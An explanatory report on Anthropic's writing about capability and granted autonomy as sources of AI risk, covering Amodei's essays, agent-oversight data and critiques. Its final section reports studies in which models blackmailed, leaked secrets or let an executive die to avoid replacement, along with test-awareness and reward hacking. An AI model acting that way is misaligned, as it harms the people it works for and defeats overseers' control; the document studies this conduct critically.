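# Anthropic's leaders and researchers on autonomous agents and raw capability as sources of AI risk

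## Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and the risks he draws from it

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether those dangers come mainly from a system's capability or from the autonomy it is granted. Capability is what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone lets it. Granted autonomy is the freedom people give a system to act without human approval, along with the access they give it to tools and data.

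A firm can change an AI model's capability and the autonomy it grants the model separately. Suppose staff ask a model questions in a chat window, such as what a clause in a supplier's contract means or how to word a reply, and someone reads each answer before anything happens. Then the firm connects the same model to its email account and lets it read, answer and send messages by itself. The model is no more capable than before, but a mistake now reaches the supplier before anyone has seen it. If the firm instead put a much stronger model behind the old chat window, capability would rise without any change in the autonomy the firm grants it.

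Misalignment, a system's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend, is a separate matter. An obedient model with access to an email account can still do damage by mistake, while a misaligned model confined to a chat window has to act through the people who read its answers. These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Users can grant fewer permissions, but only the companies that build the models can decide how capable to make them.

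Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has often discussed autonomous agents and raw capability as sources of AI risk, but it has not published one unified position on them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, oversaw research at OpenAI before leaving with six colleagues to start Anthropic in 2021, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

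### The definition of powerful AI

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes what the world might look like if advanced AI goes well. He writes of "powerful AI" because he finds the usual term, artificial general intelligence, imprecise and loaded with science fiction. He defines powerful AI by six properties, which he sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". These divide fairly cleanly into what a model can do and what people let it do, though he does not sort them this way himself.

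| Group | What Amodei specifies | Capability or granted autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields; can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch | Capability |
| Access to tools | Text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access; no body, but control of existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Skill with the tools is capability; people grant the access |
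| Independent work | Takes on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and does them as a smart employee would, asking for clarification where necessary | Staying on course is capability; people decide whether to leave it alone |
| Number and speed | Millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together | Multiplies the effect of both |

Intelligence is the only part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI that concerns capability alone. He uses the word to mean a general problem-solving ability that includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. A laboratory could train a model as intelligent as a Nobel Prize winner, run one copy of it on a machine with no internet connection, and have a technician approve every step. Despite its intelligence, that model would not be powerful AI in Amodei's sense.

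Amodei bases his figures for number and speed on hardware. He reasons that the computers needed to train such a model could afterwards run millions of copies of it, given the size of the clusters companies were planning for about 2027. His figure for speed roughly matches the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty.

So Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes both capability and the autonomy people grant it. When he asks what powerful AI could do for the world, or to it, he means a system that somebody has connected to the internet and left to work. His claims are easy to misread as being about capability alone.

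### What holds intelligence back

Amodei does not expect a datacenter full of geniuses to transform the world overnight. He writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He also rejects the opposite view, that real-world data and social obstacles would leave a smarter-than-human AI with little to add.

To find a middle position, Amodei borrows an idea from economics, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. More intelligence does little for a task when something else is in short supply, just as hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes. He names five things that can keep the returns low. The outside world limits speed, since experiments on cells and animals take time and many have to follow one another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some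 systems are chaotic, so small errors compound exponentially and even an enormous gain in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. Human institutions and habits slow things down, as with the legal requirements on clinical trials. Finally, physical laws impose limits, such as the speed of light.

He expects intelligence to find ways around most of these over longer periods, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. He is optimistic about biology even in the short run. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. His favourite example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the part of the bacterial immune system it is based on, but they took another 25 years to realise that they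 could use it to edit genes, a delay he attributes to the lack of someone to make the connection.

But the estimate depends in good part on what people connect the AI to, as well as on its intelligence. Sceptical biologists object that AI can analyse data but cannot produce better data. Amodei answers that he has in mind a virtual biologist that designs experiments and runs them by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do. Without the robots and the authority to direct people, the limits he lists become much harder to get around.

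One of the five limits, laws and the wish not to hurt anyone, also differs from the rest because it restrains an AI only if the AI respects it or people can enforce it. Amodei notes in passing that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm humans, and that an unaligned one brings the discussion back to risk. A misaligned AI might skip ethics review, for example, though it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

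### Five risks, and which of them need an AI that acts alone

Amodei followed in January 2026 with a longer essay about risk, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He repeats the definition and asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a country of 50 million such geniuses appears in about 2027, able to take ten mental steps for every one a human takes. He lists five things to worry about.

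The first, which he calls "autonomy risks", is that the country may have hostile aims of its own and may pursue them through weapons, cyber operations, influence or manufacturing. This risk requires an AI that acts alone, since no human gives the order.

In the risk Amodei calls misuse for destruction, the geniuses do exactly what people ask, like mercenaries, and some of the people asking are terrorists or disturbed individuals. He argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Someone with the skill to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while loners who want to kill at random usually lack the skill and discipline. A model that talks them through a long technical process, as a help desk would, gives them the ability. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling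 the chance of success in several relevant areas, and the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a result.

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that few violent people may have the patience for a months-long project, even with an expert helping them, so the attacks that AI makes possible may not happen. He thinks this offers little protection because motives change, ideologically driven terrorists are often patient, and an attack only has to happen once.

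In this scenario the model only answers questions in a chat window, and a human does all the acting. The model needs no email account or goals of its own. Cutting its permissions would accomplish almost nothing, so the defences Amodei describes limit what it will say. The model is trained to refuse, and a separate program, called a classifier, detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons. Removing the dangerous knowledge itself is awkward. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that stress-tests new models, told CBS News that the abilities that could help make a biological weapon are usually the ones that could help make vaccines.

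Misuse for seizing power is a mixed case. The AI obeys its owner, perhaps a dictator or a rogue company, but it is so useful to that owner because it acts without other people. Present-day autocrats need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Amodei fears swarms of armed drones that a handful of people could command without anyone else's cooperation. The drones would have to be granted a great deal of autonomy. He also fears surveillance that reads everyone's messages, propaganda fitted to each person, and an AI strategist he nicknames a "virtual Bismarck", which would only have to give advice.

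AI could disrupt the economy even if neither it nor its owner is hostile. In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In his account of past automation, when machines do 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and wages may even rise. Employment falls steeply once machines do nearly everything. This suggests that the number of jobs lost will depend partly on how many tasks firms let AI finish without a person. The fifth category, indirect effects, is a catch-all that includes sudden changes to human biology, people becoming addicted to AI or letting it run their lives, and a loss of purpose. Some of these could arise from conversation with AI alone.

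In Amodei's essay, "autonomy risks" concern the AI's goals, specifically whether the country of geniuses is hostile or shares human values. The term is easy to misread because autonomy often means permission, both in ordinary speech and in Amodei's own interviews. Two months before the essay, in November 2025, he told the television programme *60 Minutes*, "The more autonomy we give these systems… the more we can worry," as Çelebi (2025) reported. The four defences he proposes in the essay fit its meaning of autonomy and do not include narrower permissions: better methods of training a model's character, including a written constitution of values for Claude; research that looks inside models to find out why they behave as they do; monitoring of models in use, with public disclosure of problems; and laws that begin by requiring transparency.

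### Between "it cannot happen" and "it is inevitable"

Amodei assumes the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. Whether it would choose to is uncertain, and he approaches that question by rejecting two confident answers.

Amodei disagrees with people who argue that a model trained to follow instructions has no more source of murderous impulses than a robot vacuum cleaner does. He thinks experience has already refuted this, because developers have seen models deceive, flatter, blackmail and cheat by hacking their software environments. He describes training a model as closer to growing something than to building it.

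The pessimists argue that developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug, and that gaining power helps with nearly all of them. They conclude that the model learns to seek power in general, carries the habit into the real world, and eventually takes control away from humans. Amodei considers this a vague argument about incentives that its supporters have mistaken for a proof. He objects most to what he considers a hidden assumption, that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. In his view, Anthropic's research suggests that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters, or "personas", from the human writing they learn from, and that later training selects among those characters more than it installs a new goal.

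Amodei accepts a weaker claim, which he thinks is more robust. Models develop strange behaviours for many reasons. Some fraction of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, some fraction will be destructive, and the scale of the harm could grow as the models do. For example, a model might absorb the plots of stories in which machines rebel, or conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat every other player. Amodei's argument does not depend on any particular scenario. He sees the danger in "the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence, and poor controllability".

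That list mixes capability with granted autonomy. Intelligence is a capability, and so is coherence, the ability to stick to a purpose through a long task. Amodei observes that coherence increases as systems become more capable. Agency is partly a skill and partly a permission, since a model cannot direct its own steps unless someone lets it. Poor controllability is a failure of training and is close to misalignment. A jump in capability therefore raises at least two of the four ingredients, even if nobody grants new permissions.

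Capability also makes the problem harder to detect. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised during some of its pre-release alignment tests that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered the internal workings of a test model to make it treat the situation as real, it behaved worse. To critics who say such experiments entrap the models, Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain traps too. He also does not trust many AIs to keep one another in check, because companies use similar training methods and may build everything on a few base models, so the failures could be correlated.

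### Mowshowitz's objection

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Amodei's essay good in many respects but criticizes its treatment of capability. For most of the essay's analysis, Amodei's geniuses stay at Nobel level once they reach it. Mowshowitz thinks they obviously would not. He expects them to build better AI, solve robotics and get more out of their chips, so that humanity would pass the point of no return well before anyone had to work out how to live beside them for years. His objection is about what happens after powerful AI arrives. He expects it to arrive later than Amodei does, and gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

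Amodei says in the 2026 essay that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, that the current generation may be only a year or two from building the next one by itself, and that this loop could give whoever leads a runaway advantage. In 2024 he had expected a weaker loop. He wrote in a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI will probably help create more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what AI can do.

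I don't think — 

a critic could reply — that slow cell cultures would do much to stop an AI from outwitting the people who supervise it. The reply has force. Amodei's limits of 2024 concern the pace of progress in the physical world, and in the 2026 essay the self-improvement loop mostly serves to explain why powerful AI may come soon and why democracies must not fall behind. It hardly figures in the chapter on autonomy risks, where it would matter most.

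It is less clear than Mowshowitz suggests that the loop would start at once. One reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *On the Adolescence of Technology* argued that an AI robustly smarter than humans would see the danger of building something smarter than itself, and would wait until it had solved the alignment problem on its own behalf. Another thought this was too hopeful and expected companies to train AI researchers whose main drive is to do research now.

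Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei plays down the stakes by using the civilised-sounding term "autonomy risks" when "AI takeover" would tell readers what he means. The complaint is fair about the label but less so about the text, in which Amodei writes of models that might decide to exterminate humanity.

Whether Amodei caricatures the pessimists is harder to settle. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says they never assumed a single goal. A superintelligence that wants a hundred things, he argues, is as dangerous as one that wants only paperclips, because power is useful for almost any set of aims. A LessWrong reader rejected the charge of caricature, arguing that a system maximising a hundred simple goals would still behave as if it had one narrow goal. The reader still thought Amodei was wrong, mainly in calling a carefully argued conclusion a hidden assumption,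 and recommended another essay, on why to expect a ruthless superintelligence, as a better response to him than Yudkowsky's. The dispute reflects a disagreement about capability. Amodei is reassured by the tangled personas of the models he has studied. Mowshowitz thinks the tangle is a way of coping with limitations and expects it to disappear as they do. If so, evidence from weaker models is a poor guide to stronger ones.

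Slowing the growth of capability would allow more time to understand the risks. In January 2026 Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because rival companies and authoritarian states would carry on. He thought only a slight slowdown was possible, if democracies denied autocracies the chips they needed to catch up. Mowshowitz faulted him for not even discussing how to build the capacity to slow down further if necessary. Later that year, Amodei argued for slowing down.

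## Anthropic's 2025 framework for agents and its data on how much autonomy people grant

Anyone who builds a product on an AI model can require approval for some of the model's actions. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* described how the company tries to do this. An agent is an AI model that directs its own steps and use of tools to reach a goal. A chatbot asked to help plan a wedding offers suggestions, whereas an agent might research venues, compare prices and draw up a budget while the couple does other things.

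### Five principles

The five principles are human control, transparency, alignment with human values, privacy, and security. Anthropic writes that agents must work autonomously because their independence is "exactly what makes them valuable", but it also wants people to keep control over how an agent pursues their goals, especially before high-stakes decisions.

The framework's example is an agent that helps a company manage expenses and notices that the company is overspending on software subscriptions. The agent only has to read the accounts to find this out. But someone may be relying on the software, so Anthropic expects that the company would want a person to approve cancelling a subscription. The agent is equally capable at both steps, but it needs approval for the second because a mistake there would have consequences.

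Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, followed the same rule in 2025. By default it could read the files in the folder where the user had started it, but it had to ask before changing code or systems. Users could interrupt it at any time and give it standing permission for routine tasks. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have instead started by default in a mode where an automated check reviews actions in place of the user (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

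Transparency lets people see why an agent is doing something. Suppose a manager asks an agent to reduce the number of customers who leave, and it starts contacting the facilities team about office layouts. The manager would be baffled unless the agent explained that customers leave more often when their sales representatives sit in a noisy open office. With that explanation, the manager can check the data. Claude Code shows its plan as a running checklist, but Anthropic says it is still looking for the right level of detail, since too much information overwhelms people.

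An agent can also misjudge what its user wants. If someone asks it to organise their files, it might try to help by deleting apparent duplicates and rebuilding the whole folder structure, because it lacks context. Anthropic is more concerned about agents that work against their users, which it has seen in tests of "extreme scenarios", including some in which models resorted to blackmail. It says it cannot yet measure value alignment reliably, partly because it is hard to evaluate harmful and innocent causes of misalignment at once. Until it can, it considers transparency and control particularly important, which leaves much of an agent's safety to the person watching it.

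The privacy principle covers agents that carry information from one task into another. For example, an agent might reveal one department's confidential decision while helping another. The security principle covers outsiders who take over an agent, often by prompt injection (hiding malicious instructions in material the agent reads). Much of the protection against both comes from restricting which data and tools the agent can access.

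### Model, harness, tools and environment

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) divides an agent into four components. The model supplies the intelligence. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails the model works under, such as a rule never to submit an expense claim without the user's confirmation. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email and expense software. Without them, Claude could read a hotel receipt but could not file it. The environment is the setting where the agent runs and the files and systems it can access there.

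An agent's behaviour depends on all four components, so an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through a carelessly built harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. Anthropic observes that most policy discussion nevertheless centres on the model. It finds this understandable, because core capabilities come from the model and one new generation can noticeably change what agents can do. In this report's terms, capability comes mainly from the model, while the other three components largely determine how much autonomy people grant it. The division is imperfect, because Anthropic treats each component as both a source of capability and a possible point of oversight.

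Anthropic expects two dangers, misread intentions and prompt injection, to worsen as agents become more capable and as businesses trust them with more consequential actions. It does not estimate how much each trend contributes.

University of Washington researchers Feng, McDonald and Zhang had already made a sharper distinction in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), arguing that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They defined five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They also separated autonomy from access to tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has a lot of autonomy but little power to affect anything.

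*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, placed chat assistants at levels one to three on a similar scale of autonomy and browser agents at levels four and five. Some browser agents gave users no way to step in during a task. A single product could also operate at level one in ordinary chat and at levels three to five in a "deep research" mode.

### How much autonomy people grant

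Developers can closely supervise a capable agent, but their customers may not want to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used two sources of data to examine how much autonomy users grant agents. Claude Code provided whole sessions from a single product. The public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software, covered thousands of customers, but Anthropic could examine only isolated tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message.

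Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question, or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

Experienced users also gave Claude Code more autonomy. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise, since someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. It acknowledges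 that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

On the API, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This is partly because approving each step becomes tedious when there are hundreds, but people were still supervising less closely on the tasks that demanded more capability.

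Anthropic then had Claude score a sample of 998,481 API tool calls for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Most were low-risk, and almost half were for software engineering. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Among the groups of similar calls with high scores, those retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk, and those trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

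These figures are rough because Claude did the scoring. When staff checked its work, its findings of no human involvement were nearly always right, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. The data also cover only Anthropic's models, and agents that make many calls in a row, as programming agents do, count for more in the sample.

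### Does autonomy follow capability?

The longest turns lengthened steadily, without a jump at each new model release. Anthropic reasons that there would have been sharp jumps if autonomy depended only on capability. It suggests that users were also learning to trust the tool and trying more ambitious work, while the product improved. It concludes that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang."

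The smooth curve is weak evidence for this. It plots a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes, and users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do. Anthropic points out that a more capable model might also finish the same job faster, which would shorten its turns and hide part of its effect. The rise was also interrupted. The longest turns became shorter after mid-January, while the number of Claude Code users was doubling, and then, according to Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, rebounded with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The timing of the rebound is consistent with capability mattering, although a single case proves little.

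Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, provides better evidence. A typical prompt from a novice set off about five actions by Claude, and one from an expert about twelve. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for model family, month and type of work. So people with similar models delegate different amounts, which supports Anthropic's claim that capability is not the whole explanation. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it.

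The overhang is harder to establish. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That could equally mean that staff trusted it more or that better models needed less help. Anthropic also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It warns against comparing this directly with its own data, because METR measures how long a human would need and Anthropic measures how long Claude runs. Part of the overhang may also be firms' sensible caution about leaving an agent alone with a job it will fail half the time.

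In *SWE-chat*, Stanford researchers Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) partially checked Anthropic's findings using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Their results for Claude Code agree with Anthropic's on the length of turns, but not on how readily Claude asks for guidance.

| Measure in Claude Code | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
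|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| User interrupts | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | 3.5% to 5.2% of turns |
| Claude stops to ask for clarification | More often than users interrupt | 3.0% to 3.2% of turns |

The disagreement matters because Anthropic trains Claude to stop and ask, and presents this habit as a safeguard. Baumann and colleagues suspect that agents are gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to seek guidance. Users compensated by correcting or rejecting Claude's work after roughly 46% of prompts. Across all the agents in the data, code from sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code people wrote themselves. The developers were early adopters who volunteered, so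 neither dataset represents users in general.

### What human approval is worth

From its usage data, Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. It argues that such a rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that the important thing is whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but there is good evidence that routine approval is a poor safeguard.

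In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. In a more direct test, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on code and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it.

Outside researchers describe the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Some prompts were too obscure to judge, such as a request to run a short script whose contents the user could not see. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the usual alternative to asking the user is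 to have a second AI model review the agent's actions, and that users may have little or no control over that model.

This casts doubt on Anthropic's interpretation of rising automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust". *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Some users may turn off the prompts because they have given up reading them. The rise in interruptions suggests that many still pay attention, but it cannot show whether they catch the actions that matter.

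Anthropic's Plan Mode addresses part of this by having Claude present a whole plan for the user to edit and approve before it starts. Users can then think about strategy instead of dozens of separate steps, though they have to trust that the agent will do what the plan describes.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers want a firm upper limit on autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviews agent products and earlier research and compares the benefits and risks for 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. It ranks agents on five levels, from a program in which the model's output has no effect on what happens next to one in which the model writes and runs new code. Its main conclusion is that risks to people grow as users give up control.

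Their argument applies even to an AI that is neither brilliant nor hostile. A model that gets facts wrong in a chat gives a bad answer, but a model that chooses its own tools can act on the same error, and over many steps the errors can compound. An agent with access to a bank account could empty it. For these risks, a more accurate model would be safer at any given level of autonomy. By contrast, the hostile "country of geniuses" that Amodei fears would be more dangerous the more capable it was.

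Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. Their evidence is a structured review of what could go wrong, and it does not measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy.

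Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help science understand human intelligence, or offset human error and irrationality. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, which some expect to be fully autonomous, will help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over such a system. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, also oppose full autonomy and reject any time limit on the ban. They criticise a 2023 proposal for fully autonomous AI, arguing that such AI would inherit the weaknesses of existing machine learning.

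The two groups define full autonomy differently, however. For Adewumi and colleagues, a fully autonomous system develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. For Mitchell and colleagues, it writes and runs its own code beyond predefined constraints. Claude Code routinely writes and runs code, but it meets neither definition because users set its tasks and can restrict its permissions. A ban on full autonomy would therefore not settle most of the choices that Anthropic and its customers now face. The graded levels of Feng and colleagues are more useful for those choices.

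Semi-autonomy also depends on the people who are supposed to be in control. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise an automated system do less of the work themselves, so they lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails. In their view, vendors' published frameworks, including Anthropic's approach of April 2026, overlook what users need to supervise well. Anthropic's approach relies on input at the start of a task and on the agent to call the user back. If developers then train agents on the approvals of tired users, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

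One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The three authors reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for authority to act in the middle of a plan. They recommend planting errors to test reviewers' attention, rotating staff, and having people regularly do the work without AI. Much of their evidence comes from older forms of automation and early studies of AI use, so the size of the effect in people who supervise agents remains uncertain. If the authors are right, growing capability weakens human control even when nobody grants an agent new permissions, because people get less practice at the work they are meant to check.

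## The Agentic Misalignment study and what it shows

In June 2025, two months before publishing its framework for agents, Anthropic released a study of what it named agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent deliberately chooses a harmful action. The researchers placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, gave them harmless goals, and let them read and send email without anyone's approval. The models then discovered that the company planned to replace them, or that its plans conflicted with their goal. Models from every developer responded, at least some of the time, with harmful acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets to a competitor.

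Software developer Simon Willison's blog post *Agentic Misalignment*, named after the study, gives the blackmail rates for five models in one scenario. Over 100 runs per model, the rates were 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for both GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The top figure appeared in headlines, including Fortune's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025).

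The figure is easy to misread because the researchers built the scenario to leave the model no acceptable way out. According to Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch, one of the study's authors, said they went through hundreds of prompts, adding details until harmful action looked like the only option. Anthropic said that models generally preferred ethical means when they had any, and that it knew of no case of such harmful behavior in real use.

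### What the experimenters changed

An experiment could separate the effects of autonomy and capability by changing one and holding the other fixed. To test autonomy, researchers could put the same model in the same scenario twice, once with free use of email and once with a person approving each message. To test capability, they could keep the email access and compare weaker and stronger versions of a model that had received the same safety training.

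Willison, Lynch and TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* report that Anthropic did neither. The researchers varied the threat to the model and the conflict of goals, and found that either was enough to set off harmful behaviour. The models could use email freely throughout, so the results are evidence about what provokes a model that is already free to act. They cannot by themselves show whether autonomy or capability is the greater source of risk.

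Comparing the 16 models does not fill the gap, because they differ in developer and safety training as well as capability. The rates also follow no obvious order. In the most extreme scenario, which Anthropic labelled highly unrealistic, a model could prevent its replacement by letting an executive die. Willison's figures show Claude Sonnet 3.6 doing this in 93% of runs, the newer Sonnet 3.7 never, Sonnet 4 in 22% and Opus 4 in 65%. If capability were driving the behaviour, Sonnet 3.6 should not have had the highest rate of the four.

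Lynch described the threat that triggered the models' misbehaviour as "replacement or reduced autonomy". If real agents react the same way, a firm that grants broad permissions and plans to cut them back at the first sign of trouble could provoke the behaviour it fears, at least where the agent can read about the plan. Starting with narrow permissions would avoid this.

### The case for withholding access

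Lynch also suggested that nobody had seen such behaviour in real use because most agents at the time had limited permissions. Many could read email but not send it, needed human approval to act, or ran in isolated environments. On this view, a misaligned model does little harm because it lacks the means. That is plausible, but the study did not test it. Another explanation is that real agents rarely encounter a situation like the one that took researchers hundreds of attempts to construct.

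Several outside readers concluded that people should be careful about what they let agents do. Willison highlighted Anthropic's warning against giving models both a lot of information and the power to take important, unmonitored actions. In May 2026, after reading about an experiment in which an AI agent pestered suppliers and wasted police time, Willison (2026) argued that operators should keep a person in the loop for outbound actions that affect other people. This is less demanding than requiring approval for every action, and it would catch a blackmail email if the reviewer read it. However, Anthropic's test of Claude Code users suggests that many reviewers would not read it.

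TechTalks recommended that developers chart how much information an agent can see against what it can do, and require human oversight where both are high. It also advised them to use the smallest model that can do the job, arguing that more capable models can develop more complex harmful behaviours. The simulation results offer little support for the second recommendation. Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash let the executive die in 83% of runs, compared with 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

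Mowshowitz doubts that restraint will last. He thought that agents in 2025 would do such things only if people were richly "asking for it", but he expected people to ask for it more and more by connecting agents to critical systems and making them more capable. He thinks agents are too valuable for people not to deploy them. If he is right, autonomy and capability will tend to increase together, which will make it harder to tell which of them caused an accident.

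### Are contrived tests informative?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, makes the most thorough case against drawing strong conclusions from such tests. It compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Those projects produced anecdotes such as that of a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

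Summerfield and colleagues distinguish capability from propensity, the tendency to attempt something. In their view, the blackmail test shows that models can produce harmful behaviour, but reveals little about their propensity to do so or how often it would happen in the real world. They compare this to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly but is not therefore likely to be violent. Nobody knows whether the models would have behaved the same way in a less contrived test.

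The comparison to an actor is limited because an agent with a working email account would send a real threat, whatever it believed it was doing. A model that blackmails people because it thinks it is in a thriller is still dangerous if it can mistake an ordinary office for fiction.

Summerfield and colleagues also say that studies of scheming often lack control conditions, though they do not apply every criticism to every study. Anthropic did use a control in its most extreme scenario, excluding any model that let the executive die more than 1% of the time when the scenario gave it no reason to. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain the high rates.

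A blogger known as Nostalgebraist, who had called the study "deeply, offensively unserious work", tested its findings more directly. According to Mowshowitz, Nostalgebraist rewrote the scenario to resemble real use and to remove any good reason for the model to object to its replacement. To the blogger's surprise, Claude Opus 4 still often schemed to preserve itself, though this seemed to depend heavily on one line of the instructions that prompted the model to think about its goals. Lynch replied that the behaviour persisted without that line. Both could be right if the original scenario put enough pressure on the model in other ways.

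The dispute over a single line suggests that people may be able to turn dangerous behaviour on or off by accident. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends tests like Anthropic's but calls for a way to measure how "agentic" a prompt is, so researchers can compare their prompts with those that businesses write. Until someone develops such a measure, it will be hard to say how much ordinary use differs from the test.

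Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended the study as an existence proof. Anthropic had trained its models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and did not want them to commit blackmail even in an unrealistic setting. A member of the company's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the study was also meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). Neither aim requires the scenario to be typical, so neither is a reason to treat 96% as an estimate of risk in real use.

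Amodei answers the charge of entrapment by arguing that ordinary training may contain traps nobody has noticed. He supports this with an experiment that used real production training environments. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently decided that it must be a "bad person", and went on to behave destructively in other ways. The company solved the problem by telling the model to cheat whenever it could, so that cheating no longer conflicted with being good.

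Amodei expects such traps to be especially likely around the point where AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it can then do many more things, including hide its actions. His example is good evidence that developers can set a trap unintentionally. It does not show how often models misbehave outside the laboratory, which is the estimate Summerfield and colleagues want.

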